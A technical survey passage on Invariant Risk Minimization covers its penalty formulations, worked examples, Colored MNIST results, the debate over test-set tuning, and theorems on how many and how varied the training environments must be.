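To prove the forward direction, write $v = \Phi^\top w$ and suppose that $w$ is optimal in environment $e$. Then the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$, which is $\Phi \nabla R^e(v)$ by the chain rule, is zero. Multiplying by $w^\top$ gives $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. For the converse, consider the single feature $v^\top x$ with a scalar multiplier. At 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the multiplier is $v^\top \nabla R^e(v)$, which is zero by assumption. Since the loss is convex, 1 is an optimal multiplier in every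 environment.

The condition means that scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. Kamath and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, where a single multiplier allows exactly the same predictors as a linear classifier on any number of features. Every predictor that satisfies the exact IRM constraint also meets this condition, but so do some predictors that are not invariant, as a later section explains.

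In the worked example, a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ passes in a given environment if

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b)^2 + b^2 - a - 2b\big] + b^2 = 0.$$

This equation describes an ellipse of possible weights. The ellipse for $\sigma^2 = 10$ includes that environment's least-squares solution, $a = 1/11$ and $b = 10/11$, so the equation from one environment does not rule out predictors that use the symptom. Dividing each environment's equation by its $\sigma^2$ and subtracting one from the other leaves $b^2/20 = 0$. So $b$ is 0 and $a$ is either 0 or 1, which gives the same two predictors as the exact problem.

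With more inputs and squared loss, each environment contributes an ellipsoid. These ellipsoids can intersect in several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the problem therefore remains non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

### IRMv1

For squared loss, $D_{\text{lin}}$ is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier, apart from a constant factor. Gradients exist for other losses too, which leads to the final version:

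$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

$\Phi$ is now the entire predictor, usually a neural network, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier that always equals 1. If the network has several outputs, the same multiplier applies to all of them.

With squared loss, the gradient is zero when the product of the prediction $\Phi(X)$ and the error $\Phi(X) - Y$ averages to zero. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) gives the equivalent condition for classification with cross-entropy loss. The condition is $\mathbb{E}[o(p - y)] = 0$ in every environment, where $o$ is the network's raw output, $p$ is the corresponding probability, and $y$ is the label, 0 or 1.

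*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) gives a shorter derivation of IRMv1. It replaces each inner minimization in the exact problem with the requirement that the gradient be zero, reduces the classifier to a single number, and adds the requirement to the loss as a penalty. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), many later methods build on the IRMv1 penalty.

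Networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, so the gradient in the penalty is a noisy estimate. Squaring this estimate gives a value that is too large on average, by the estimate's variance. This bias can reverse the ranking of two predictors. In the first environment of the worked example, the true squared gradient is 0 for $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and 0.34 for the ERM weights, 1/16 and 15/16. With mini-batches of 100 examples, the squared estimates average 4 for $X_1$ and about 1.1 for the ERM weights, so $X_1$, the cause, looks less invariant than the ERM predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two independent mini-batches. Their errors are unrelated, so the product equals the true squared gradient on average.

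The procedure for each training step is:

1. Draw a random batch of examples from each environment and split it into two halves.
2. Run the network on each half, multiply its outputs by the dummy number 1, and compute the average loss.
3. Differentiate each half's loss with respect to the dummy number, and multiply the two derivatives. This is the environment's penalty.
4. Add up the losses of all the environments, plus $\lambda$ times their penalties.
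5. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce this total, leaving the dummy number at 1.

When $\lambda$ is zero, IRMv1 is the same as ERM. As $\lambda$ grows to infinity, IRMv1 approaches the exact problem restricted to a single-number classifier, but it can do so slowly. In the worked example, one of the two ellipses lies inside the other and touches it only at $\hat{Y} = X_1$, so the penalty is almost flat for predictors that give $X_2$ a small weight. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$, the best solution still gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.055 and $X_1$ a weight of 0.99. If someone sets $X_2$ to one million, the squared error is about 3 billion, much less than the 830 billion for the regression on both inputs in the first environment. The out-of-distribution risk is still infinite at any finite $\lambda$.

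*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that $\lambda$ often takes considerable effort to tune. The penalty can be too weak to enforce invariance if $\lambda$ is too small, while a very large $\lambda$ can make it so strong that the network fails to learn all the useful patterns.

### The two-bit environments

Kamath and colleagues study IRMv1 in a setting small enough to solve by hand. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. There are two cues, each of which is a copy of the label with random errors:

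- $X_1$ differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment.
- $X_2$ differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment.

$X_1$ is the invariant cue and $X_2$ the varying cue, and their errors are independent. In the favourable case, $\alpha$ is 0.25, and $\beta_e$ is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other, so $X_2$ is the more accurate cue in both. Kamath and colleagues define the squared loss as half the squared error.

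ERM sees the pooled data, in which $X_2$ is wrong 15% of the time. Its prediction is the average label for each combination of cues. When both cues are 1, that average is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.85 - 0.25 \times 0.15}{0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15} = 0.889.$$

When $X_1$ is 1 and $X_2$ is −1, the same calculation gives −0.308. ERM thus follows $X_2$ whenever the cues disagree, though with less confidence.

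In both environments, the average label is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ when $X_1 = 1$ and $-0.5$ when $X_1 = -1$. A representation that keeps only $X_1$ therefore gives the invariant predictor $0.5X_1$. Kamath and colleagues prove that the only other invariant predictor always predicts zero. The loss is 0.375 for $0.5X_1$ and 0.5 for the zero predictor, so $0.5X_1$ is the IRM solution.

The gradient test gives the same result. For a prediction $f$, the gradient of this loss is the average of $f^2$ minus the average of $fY$. When $f = 0.5X_1$, $f^2$ is always 0.25. The average of $X_1Y$ is 0.5, so the average of $fY$ is also 0.25, and the gradient is zero whatever the error rate of $X_2$. For the ERM predictor, the gradient is about −0.042 in the first environment and 0.042 in the second, so larger predictions would reduce the loss in the first environment and smaller ones in the second. The two gradients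 cancel in the pooled data, so this conflict does not show up in the pooled loss that ERM minimizes.

Now suppose that the varying cue becomes wrong 90% of the time.

| Error rate of $X_2$ | Loss of ERM | Loss of IRM | Loss of always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (training) | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 (training) | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 (new environment) | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

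In the new environment, the ERM prediction has the wrong sign 90% of the time, and its loss is almost twice that of always predicting zero. The IRM predictor is wrong 25% of the time, as it was in training. The single-number version of IRM finds the same predictor here, though it can fail when the invariant cue is more accurate.

These calculations use exact probabilities, which a real sample only approximates. To imitate sampling error, Kamath and colleagues took three environments with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta_e$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and changed the error rates by up to 0.005, a typical sampling error for several thousand examples. At small values of $\lambda$, IRMv1 gave similar results with and without these changes. Above a certain $\lambda$, it abruptly switched to predicting zero in the altered environments, because the error rate of $X_1$ now differed slightly between them and no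 useful predictor passed the test exactly. With a finite sample, a larger $\lambda$ is therefore not always better, and Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing it at an appropriate rate as the sample grows.

### Synthetic regressions

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the worked example, in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ have ten dimensions each. They varied three things, which gave eight setups:

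- whether a hidden variable also influences $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$
- whether the learner sees the original variables or a scrambled version, in which each input is a mixture of causes and effects
- whether the noise that changes between environments is in $Y$ or in $X_2$

Each experiment had three training environments of 1,000 samples each, which differed in noise level (0.2, 2 or 5). The researchers used the environment at level 5 to choose $\lambda$. They compared IRMv1 with ERM and with invariant causal prediction (ICP). Because they had generated the data, they could compare the estimated weights with the true ones. A perfect result would have the right weights on the causes and zero weight on the effects.

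"Invariant Risk Minimization" reports that IRMv1 estimated both kinds of weight most accurately in all eight setups, and that in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. ICP rejected most of the variables, so it had small errors on the effects but large errors on the causes. The comparison favors IRM, however, because scrambling, the hidden variable and changing noise in $Y$ each violate ICP's assumptions, so ICP's guarantee covers only one of the eight setups. The experiments still support the claim that IRM works under conditions where ICP does not, at least when the relationships are linear.

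### Colored MNIST

The other experiment uses images. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label better than their shape does, but only in training. Arjovsky and colleagues constructed it as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Flip the final label with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. The result determines whether the digit is red or green.

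According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), each training environment in Colored MNIST has 25,000 images and the test environment has 10,000. The favourable two-bit case is an abstract version of this task, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. It gives the network $X_1$ as a single bit, while Colored MNIST requires the network to learn to read the digit from the image.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. As an oracle, they also trained a network with ERM on grayscale images, so that it could not use colour.

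| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect use of shape alone (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect use of colour alone (theoretical) | 85% | 10% |

The ERM network relied mostly on colour. Its training accuracy was above 85%, the most that shape and colour together allow, so it probably also memorized some images. IRMv1 came within about six percentage points of the grayscale network on the test. A network that ignored colour would be about equally accurate in training and test, but IRMv1 lost four points, so it was not fully invariant.

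The researchers checked invariance more directly by plotting how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output, separately for each environment. The curves would coincide if the network were perfectly invariant. The IRMv1 curves were closer together than the ERM curves but diverged at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few examples at those values to estimate the differences well.

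They also point out that matching features within each label could in principle solve this task just as well, because the mix of digits and the label frequencies are the same in all three environments.

### Tuning on the test environment

Kamath and colleagues object to how the original researchers chose the settings for Colored MNIST. For IRMv1, the original researchers trained networks with random settings and picked the one with the highest minimum accuracy across the two training environments and the test environment. For ERM, they chose the settings arbitrarily. *Fishr* (2021) lists the result of the IRMv1 search, which had 50 trials. The chosen network had 390 hidden units and trained for 501 steps, with a $\lambda$ of 1 during a 190-step warm-up and about 91,257 afterward.

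This matters because IRM is meant to prepare for an environment that nobody has observed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, later described choosing settings on test data as an oracle method in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), and did not consider it valid benchmarking. They warned against comparing its results with those of baselines tuned without access to that data. By this standard, the gap between 66.9% and 17.1% is not a fair measure of IRM's advantage.

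There is also no easy substitute for the test environment when choosing settings such as $\lambda$. The usual approach is to set aside some of the training data and pick the settings that give the highest accuracy on it. In Colored MNIST this would favour colour, which predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training, over shape, which does so 75% of the time, so it would tend to select a small $\lambda$ and undo the effect of the penalty.

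Kamath and colleagues reran the comparison more fairly, training networks with squared loss 100 times for each method and drawing the settings at random from the same ranges as the original search. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage does not depend on picking the best run. But when they selected the IRMv1 network that did best on its own training objective, with $\lambda$ fixed at one million for the comparison, its test loss was notably worse than if it had always predicted zero. Someone with data from only the two training environments could easily have picked a network that fails in the test environment.

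The warm-up also matters. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, varied how long the network trained with ERM before IRMv1 took over. They tried five penalty weights and used the test results to choose the weight and the stopping point. Even with this help, IRMv1 reached only 54.0% accuracy on Colored MNIST from random parameters, compared with 68.9% after ERM training. A network trained on shape alone reached 72.1%.

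Zhang and colleagues also started IRMv1 and five related methods from a network that had already learned to use only shape, and gave each method the largest penalty weight in its search range. Test accuracy still fell as training continued, because the networks gradually began to use colour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties may be too weak to keep a network at the correct solution, or that predictors that use colour may also satisfy the constraints.

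## How many environments are needed, and how different

A predictor that is invariant across the training environments can still fail in a new one. With a single training environment, every representation counts as invariant, because invariance only requires that some classifier on top of the representation be optimal in all the training environments at once. Each additional environment can rule out some of the remaining unreliable predictors, but only if the relationship between the features they use and the label is different there.

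### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. In their setting, the label depends on a group of hidden variables $Z_1$:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \epsilon^e$$

The noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. A second group of hidden variables, $Z_2$, can be correlated with both $Z_1$ and the noise, for example because it contains effects of $Y$. The learner observes $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ only through $X$, a list of $d$ numbers, each a linear mixture of the two. The theorem assumes that some linear function of $X$ recovers $Z_1$ exactly, so there is a weight vector $v^*$ for which $v^* \cdot X = Z_1 \cdot \gamma$. IRM should find this predictor.

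The training environments must also be diverse enough. They lie in linear general position of degree $r$ if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them and, for every non-zero vector $x$,

$$\dim \operatorname{span}\Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[X^e X^{e\top}\big]x - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e \epsilon^e\big] \Big\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} > d - r.$$

If $x$ is the difference $v - v^*$ between a candidate's weights and the right ones, the expression in braces is the gradient at $v$ of half the squared error in environment $e$. The condition therefore means that, at every wrong predictor, the gradients from the different environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions.

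Theorem 9 of *Invariant Risk Minimization* concerns a linear representation $\Phi$ of rank $r$, which keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs and discards the rest. If the environments lie in linear general position of degree $r$, and one classifier on $\Phi$ is optimal in all of them, the resulting predictor is invariant in every possible environment. A classifier is optimal in an environment when $\Phi$ maps that environment's gradient to zero. The directions that $\Phi$ maps to zero form a space of only $d - r$ dimensions, but the gradients at any predictor other than $v^*$ span more dimensions than that, so the predictor must be $v^*$.

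A similar count gives the number of environments. For $m$ gradients to lie in some space of $d - r$ dimensions, $r(m - d + r)$ independent equations must hold. A candidate $v$ has $d$ adjustable weights, so it can usually satisfy up to $d$ equations. Wrong predictors are therefore usually ruled out once $r(m - d + r) > d$, which rearranges to $m > d - r + d/r$.

With $d = 10$ inputs and a representation of rank 5, the formula gives $10 - 5 + 2 = 7$, so the theorem requires at least eight environments. For rank 1, the formula gives $10 - 1 + 10 = 19$, so the theorem requires at least 20. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, so a rank-1 representation would require 1,568 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues find it encouraging that higher-rank representations need fewer environments, since such representations also discard less information.

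"Invariant Risk Minimization" calls the theorem pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in its experiments. Its synthetic regressions had 20 inputs, ten of which were causes of the target. The theorem requires 13 environments for a representation that keeps only those ten, but IRMv1 did well with three.

IRM also succeeds in the worked example with the exposure $X_1$, the illness $Y$ and the symptom $X_2$, although the environments there don't meet the condition. Here $d = 2$, and a representation of rank 1 would need four environments. Even a thousand would not be in linear general position if they differed only in $\sigma^2$, because the gradient at the zero predictor is $-\sigma^2(1, 2)$, which points in the same direction in every environment. The feature $2X_1 - X_2$ is therefore uncorrelated with $Y$ in all of them, so the optimal classifier on that feature always predicts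 zero. IRM rejects this predictor because its loss is high, but Theorem 9 does not take loss into account. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that environments with randomly chosen covariances avoid such alignments with probability 1, but real environments may differ in only one or two respects, as in the example.

The theorem leaves several things open:

- It gives no reason why training should produce a representation of high rank. Rosenfeld and colleagues make this criticism, pointing out that nothing connects the rank to the objective that IRM minimizes.
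- It sets no lower limit, so it doesn't reveal what happens with fewer environments.
- It assumes exact averages, as if each environment supplied unlimited data.
- It covers only linear representations and classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to define a nonlinear version of general position but could not prove that it would hold almost everywhere.

### One environment per varying cue

Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain a lower limit by assuming more about the data. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. Given the label, nature draws two groups of cues from normal distributions:

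$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant cues $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment. The $d_e$ varying cues $z_e$ have a mean and variance that depend on the environment. The learner receives an input $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ maps different sets of cues to different inputs. The equations describe the cues as effects of the label, but the relation between $y$ and $z_c$ would look the same if $z_c$ were the cause.

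Suppose that $f$ is linear and the learner has unlimited data from $E$ environments. Under some conditions on the means and variances, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if $E > d_e$, every useful invariant predictor ignores the varying cues. If $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses varying cues is also invariant across the training environments and has lower loss than the best predictor based on $z_c$ alone, so the exact solution to the IRM problem wrongly uses varying cues.

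Two environments with two varying cues are enough to show how this happens. Suppose the varying cues have means $(1, 0)$ in the first environment and $(0, 1)$ in the second, and one invariant cue has a mean of 0.5. All variances are 1, and the labels are balanced. The first varying cue is informative only in the first environment, and the second only in the second, so neither is invariant. But their sum has a mean of $y$ and a variance of 2 in both environments.

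For a normally distributed cue with mean $ym$ and variance $s$, the log-odds that the label is 1 are $2m/s$ times the cue. The coefficient is $2 \times 0.5/1 = 1$ for the invariant cue and $2 \times 1/2 = 1$ for the sum. The best classifier on these two features is therefore $z_c + z_{e,1} + z_{e,2}$ in both environments, so the predictor passes the invariance test. It also has the lowest loss of any linear predictor on the pooled data, since the two varying cues are symmetric there. IRM therefore gives the same linear predictor as ERM.

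In a third environment where the varying means are $(-1, 0)$, the predictor's score averages $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ times the label, compared with 1.5 in training. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{3}$ both there and in training.

| Predictor | Accuracy in each training environment | Accuracy in the third environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant cue alone | 69% | 69% |
| Sum of the varying cues alone | 76% | 24% |
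| All three cues (the IRM solution) | 81% | 39% |

Including the third environment in training would have shown that the sum is not invariant. With equal variances, a feature with weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ on the varying cues is invariant only if its average shift, $b_1\mu_{e,1} + b_2\mu_{e,2}$, is the same in every environment. For these three environments, that means $b_1 = b_2 = -b_1$, so both weights must be zero.

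The second row of the table illustrates another of their theorems, that a predictor using no invariant cues can be invariant across the training environments and still outperform the invariant cue. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' toy simulations, this remained possible until the number of environments reached roughly the number of varying cues minus the number of invariant ones.

The threshold is one environment too low when the variances differ. Suppose there is one varying cue, with mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second, and the same invariant cue as before. Two environments meet the threshold for one varying cue. The score $1.618z_c + z_e$ has a mean of 1.809 and a variance of 3.618 in the first environment, and 2.809 and 5.618 in the second. The variance is twice the mean in both, so the score equals the log-odds in both and the predictor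 is invariant. Its accuracy is 83% in the first environment and 88% in the second, against 69% for the invariant cue, so IRM would choose it. The proof excludes such cases with a condition on the variances, but that condition can never hold with exactly $d_e + 1$ environments. Adding one more environment removes the problem unless the score's variance is twice its mean there too.

Apart from this correction, the result is more favourable to IRM than Theorem 9. With five invariant and five varying cues, Theorem 9 requires eight environments for a representation that keeps the five invariant ones, while the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires six, or seven if the variances differ. If the same ten cues were spread over 784 pixels, Theorem 9 would require 936 environments, but the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues would still require six or seven, because its threshold depends on the number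 of varying cues, not the number of inputs. Nobody knows how many independent properties vary between collections of photographs, though lighting, season, camera and background are four of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that complex data will usually have far more varying cues than environments.

The researchers checked the threshold by training IRM on simulated data with three invariant and six varying cues. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using only the invariant cues, and 99.8% using the varying cues as long as their relation to the label held. The researchers then reversed that relation. In five runs, IRM generally did as badly as ERM with up to six environments, and about as well as the best invariant predictor with more than six. It occasionally succeeded with six, perhaps because the wrong solution is then a single point that the optimizer can miss. But training was unstable,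 and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution until the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and the learning rate.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the data

More environments help in a linear model because a linear rule that is right in enough environments must be right in all of them. A nonlinear predictor can follow one rule near the training data and a different one elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a predictor, which appears invariant in the training environments but behaves like one trained with ERM in a sufficiently different environment.

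In the simplified version of their proof, the varying cues have a variance of 1 and $f$ can be any function that preserves the cues. The construction has three steps:

1. Draw a ball around the average varying cues of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all the examples.
2. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the invariant cues.
3. Outside the balls, let it output all the cues, and apply the classifier that ERM would have chosen.

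The fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 varying cues and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about four examples in a million. With 20 varying cues it is about 8%, so the construction is a threat mainly in high dimensions. The predictor matches the best invariant predictor on all the other training examples, and its gradient penalty is roughly proportional to $p^2$.

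The constructed predictor also has a slightly lower loss than the best invariant predictor, because the ERM rule is more accurate on the few examples outside the balls. This gain is of order $p$, so for a fixed penalty weight it can exceed the penalty once $p$ is small enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the objective will often favour the constructed predictor, and that distinguishing it from the truly invariant one would take a number of examples exponential in $d_e$.

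In a new environment whose average varying cues are far from all the training averages, almost every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor does what ERM would do. If the varying cues also reverse strongly enough, and the ERM classifier worked reasonably well in every training environment, its error rate in the new environment is more than about 97.5%.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the IRMv1 objective does not rule it out. It does not show whether training would find it. To do so, a network would have to learn where the training data end and change its rule there, from a few examples in a million. It might just as easily keep using the invariant rule beyond the data. What a network does far from its training data depends on its architecture and optimizer, which the theorem's model leaves out. Similar constructions are possible for other training objectives,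 because a sufficiently flexible predictor can match any good rule on the training data and do anything elsewhere. The result therefore rules out a guarantee based on the objective alone, but it is weak evidence about trained networks.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also argue that if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments, ERM or worst-case training would do just as well as IRM. This leaves out the important case where environments overlap heavily without covering that space. Kamath and colleagues observe that Rosenfeld's construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorize them. In Colored MNIST, however, red and green digits of both classes appear in both training environments. Reversing the relation between colour and label changes the proportions but adds no new kind of image, so there are no unfamiliar images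 on which a predictor could switch rules.

### When two environments are enough

Kamath and colleagues prove a much more favourable result for the two-bit environments, which differ only in the error rate $\beta$ of the varying cue. By their Proposition 5, a predictor that is invariant across any two environments with different values of $\beta$ is invariant for all values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Training on error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 is therefore enough to find the predictors that remain invariant at 0.9.

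The reason is that the probability of each combination of cues and label is a linear function of $\beta$. A representation sorts the four possible inputs into groups, and the average label in a group is one linear function of $\beta$ divided by another. Such a ratio is either constant or never takes the same value twice. If it is equal in two environments, it is equal in all of them. The same holds for the gradient in the single-number version of IRM, which is itself linear in $\beta$ and so is zero everywhere if it is zero at two points. (Additional environments therefore do not remove the non-invariant predictors that the single-number version accepts.)

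Proposition 8 extends this to other families of environments. Suppose that the inputs and labels take finitely many values, and that their probabilities are analytic functions of continuous parameters $\theta$, such as latitude or the average age of patients. Analytic means that a power series describes the function around every point. Then almost any two environments from the family are enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant across the whole family.

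The proof uses the fact that an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a negligible set. For each representation, the difference between the average labels in two environments is an analytic function of their parameters. If the representation is not truly invariant, this difference is nonzero with probability 1 for a randomly chosen pair of environments. With finitely many inputs there are only finitely many ways to group them, so one pair can rule out all the non-invariant representations at once. This step fails for the single-number version, which has a continuous range of predictors to exclude. Kamath and colleagues can prove the result for that version only if the training environments fill a region of the parameter space, which requires infinitely many environments.

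The probabilities must vary smoothly across environments, and continuity alone is not enough. Proposition 7 gives a family in which they depend continuously but not analytically on a parameter between 0 and 1, and even training on every environment with a parameter below 1/4 does not identify the right predictors. For example, the error rate of a digit's colour might vary throughout, while that of its line thickness varies only above 1/4. Line thickness would then look invariant in infinitely many training environments, and the learner could not tell from the data that this would change.

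Proposition 8 is compatible with the nonlinear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues because the two use different standards of invariance. Kamath and colleagues assume exact probabilities, so any difference between environments, however small, disqualifies a representation. The predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues construct violates invariance, but by an exponentially small amount that no realistic sample would detect. "Almost any two environments" therefore describes what is possible with unlimited data. For example, two hospitals with nearly identical patients would meet the condition but be useless in practice.

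A method can find the right set of invariant predictors and still choose the wrong one from it. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two cues, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given the first cue alone and $0.3X_2$ given the second alone, but no predictor that uses both is invariant. The first cue is zero a third of the time in every environment. The second is zero with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. The second cue is like a medical test whose results mean the same thing everywhere but which is inconclusive more often in some places.

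The loss is 0.47 for the first predictor and $0.47 + 0.09\theta$ for the second. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second. In an environment where $\theta$ is close to 1/3, the second cue is almost always zero and the second predictor's loss approaches 0.5, the same as for always predicting zero. More environments would help only if they changed which predictor had the lower total loss in training.

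### How many examples

The results so far assume unlimited data within each environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analyses how many examples IRM and ERM need. Sampling noise makes exact invariance unattainable, so the paper allows the average squared gradient to be as large as a tolerance $\epsilon$. It distinguishes two situations.

In the first case, called covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, and the average label for a given input is the same in every environment. ERM and IRM then approach the same correct predictor as the data grow. The bounds on how many examples they need are similar, and neither method is clearly better. Photographs that people have labelled by consistent rules probably fit this case.

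In the second situation, a hidden common cause links some inputs to the label, or some inputs are effects of the label. ERM then settles on the wrong predictor even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right one, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if the number of examples is at least

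$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

$|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate predictors, and $L'$ is the largest possible gradient of the loss on one example. The distance shrinks with the square root of $\epsilon$ while the number of examples grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. For a million candidates, $L' = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 2.8 million examples. The corresponding bound for ERM to come within 0.1 of its lowest possible loss is about 14,000 examples if no single loss exceeds 1. In this situation, however, the predictor with the lowest loss is the wrong one. Both figures are upper bounds, so fewer examples may be enough.

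The number of environments must also grow with the number of inputs, $n$. When the data-generating process is a polynomial of degree $p$, Ahuja and colleagues need on the order of $n^p$ environments. In the linear case this is proportional to $n$, as in Theorem 9. For a quadratic process, doubling the number of inputs quadruples the number of environments.

Experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST fit this division. When selection bias linked colour to the label in a way that amounted to covariate shift, IRM and ERM performed similarly. When colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both, IRM did much better in the new environment, and more data did not fix ERM's poor performance.

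### What counts as sufficient diversity

Later work sometimes cites the guarantee without these conditions. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) proposes that any solution to the IRM problem recovers the causal features given "sufficient environment diversity", meaning environments that span the distributions interventions can produce. He doesn't specify a number of environments or restrict the claim to linear models. For the proof he cites a "Theorem 1" of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, but the guarantee in that paper's main text is Theorem 9, which applies to linear models.

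The example with means $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ shows that spanning the space of varying means in the usual mathematical sense is not enough. Every other mean is a linear combination of these two, yet IRM produces a predictor that fails at $(-1, 0)$. If "spanning" instead means that the training set contains every possible intervention, the proposition is safer but of little use, because no unseen environments remain to generalize to.

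Fokoué gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from several hospitals, one with higher-resolution equipment and another with younger patients. These two hospitals differ in at least two respects, image resolution and patient age, and in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, two varying cues require at least three environments. Fokoué also treats any feature with a stable relation to the label as causal, but the symptom with a stable mechanism had such a relation and was not causal.

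A guarantee for nonlinear models is possible under stronger assumptions. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that an earlier nonlinear result, for a version of IRM based on game theory, ensures invariance only across the training environments. Their own method, iCaRL, drops the IRM objective and tries to reconstruct the hidden variables behind the data:

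1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a small set of hidden variables from which it can reconstruct each input. Give it the label and the environment of each example as well.
2. Work out which of the hidden variables are direct causes of the label by examining the possible causal graphs.
3. Train a classifier on those causes alone.

The first step is the difficult one, because many different sets of hidden variables can usually explain the same data equally well. Lu and colleagues assume that, for a given label and environment, the hidden variables follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. They prove that the changes in this distribution across labels and environments then determine the hidden variables up to simple transformations. The environments therefore help identify the hidden variables, whereas IRM uses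 them only to test candidate representations produced by the network.

The method also assumes that the hidden variables produce the input in the same way in every environment and that there are no unobserved common causes. A hospital that bought a new scanner could violate the first assumption, because the same lungs would produce a different image. Lu and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without one nobody could infer the hidden variables from an image in an unseen environment.

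## Where the environments come from

IRM's guarantees assume that the data is already divided into environments, but dividing the same examples differently can produce a different predictor. In the two-bit model of Colored MNIST, shape is the invariant cue and is wrong 25% of the time, while colour is wrong 10% of the time in one source and 20% in the other. Suppose someone pools the two sources and divides the examples into two new parts, either at random or by colour. The table gives the average label in each part, which can range from −1 to 1.

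| Division | Average label when shape indicates 1 | Average label when colour indicates 1 | IRM solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By source | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.6 | Shape alone |
| At random | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.7 | Same as ERM |
| By colour | 0.889 and −0.308 | 0.7 in one part, never occurs in the other | Same as ERM |

When the data are divided at random, as with the shuffled halves in the worked example, every cue looks invariant, so IRM picks the predictor with the lowest loss. In a finite sample the halves differ slightly by chance, but these differences contain no causal information. With 10,000 examples in each half, the error rate would typically differ between halves by about 0.6 percentage points for shape and 0.5 for colour, so shape would look slightly less stable. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) defines a measure of diversity that is zero when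 the averages of the varying cues are the same in every environment, and shows that too little diversity makes it statistically impossible to recover the invariant features. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) similarly concludes that the invariant variables in regression cannot be identified when the environments have identical distributions.

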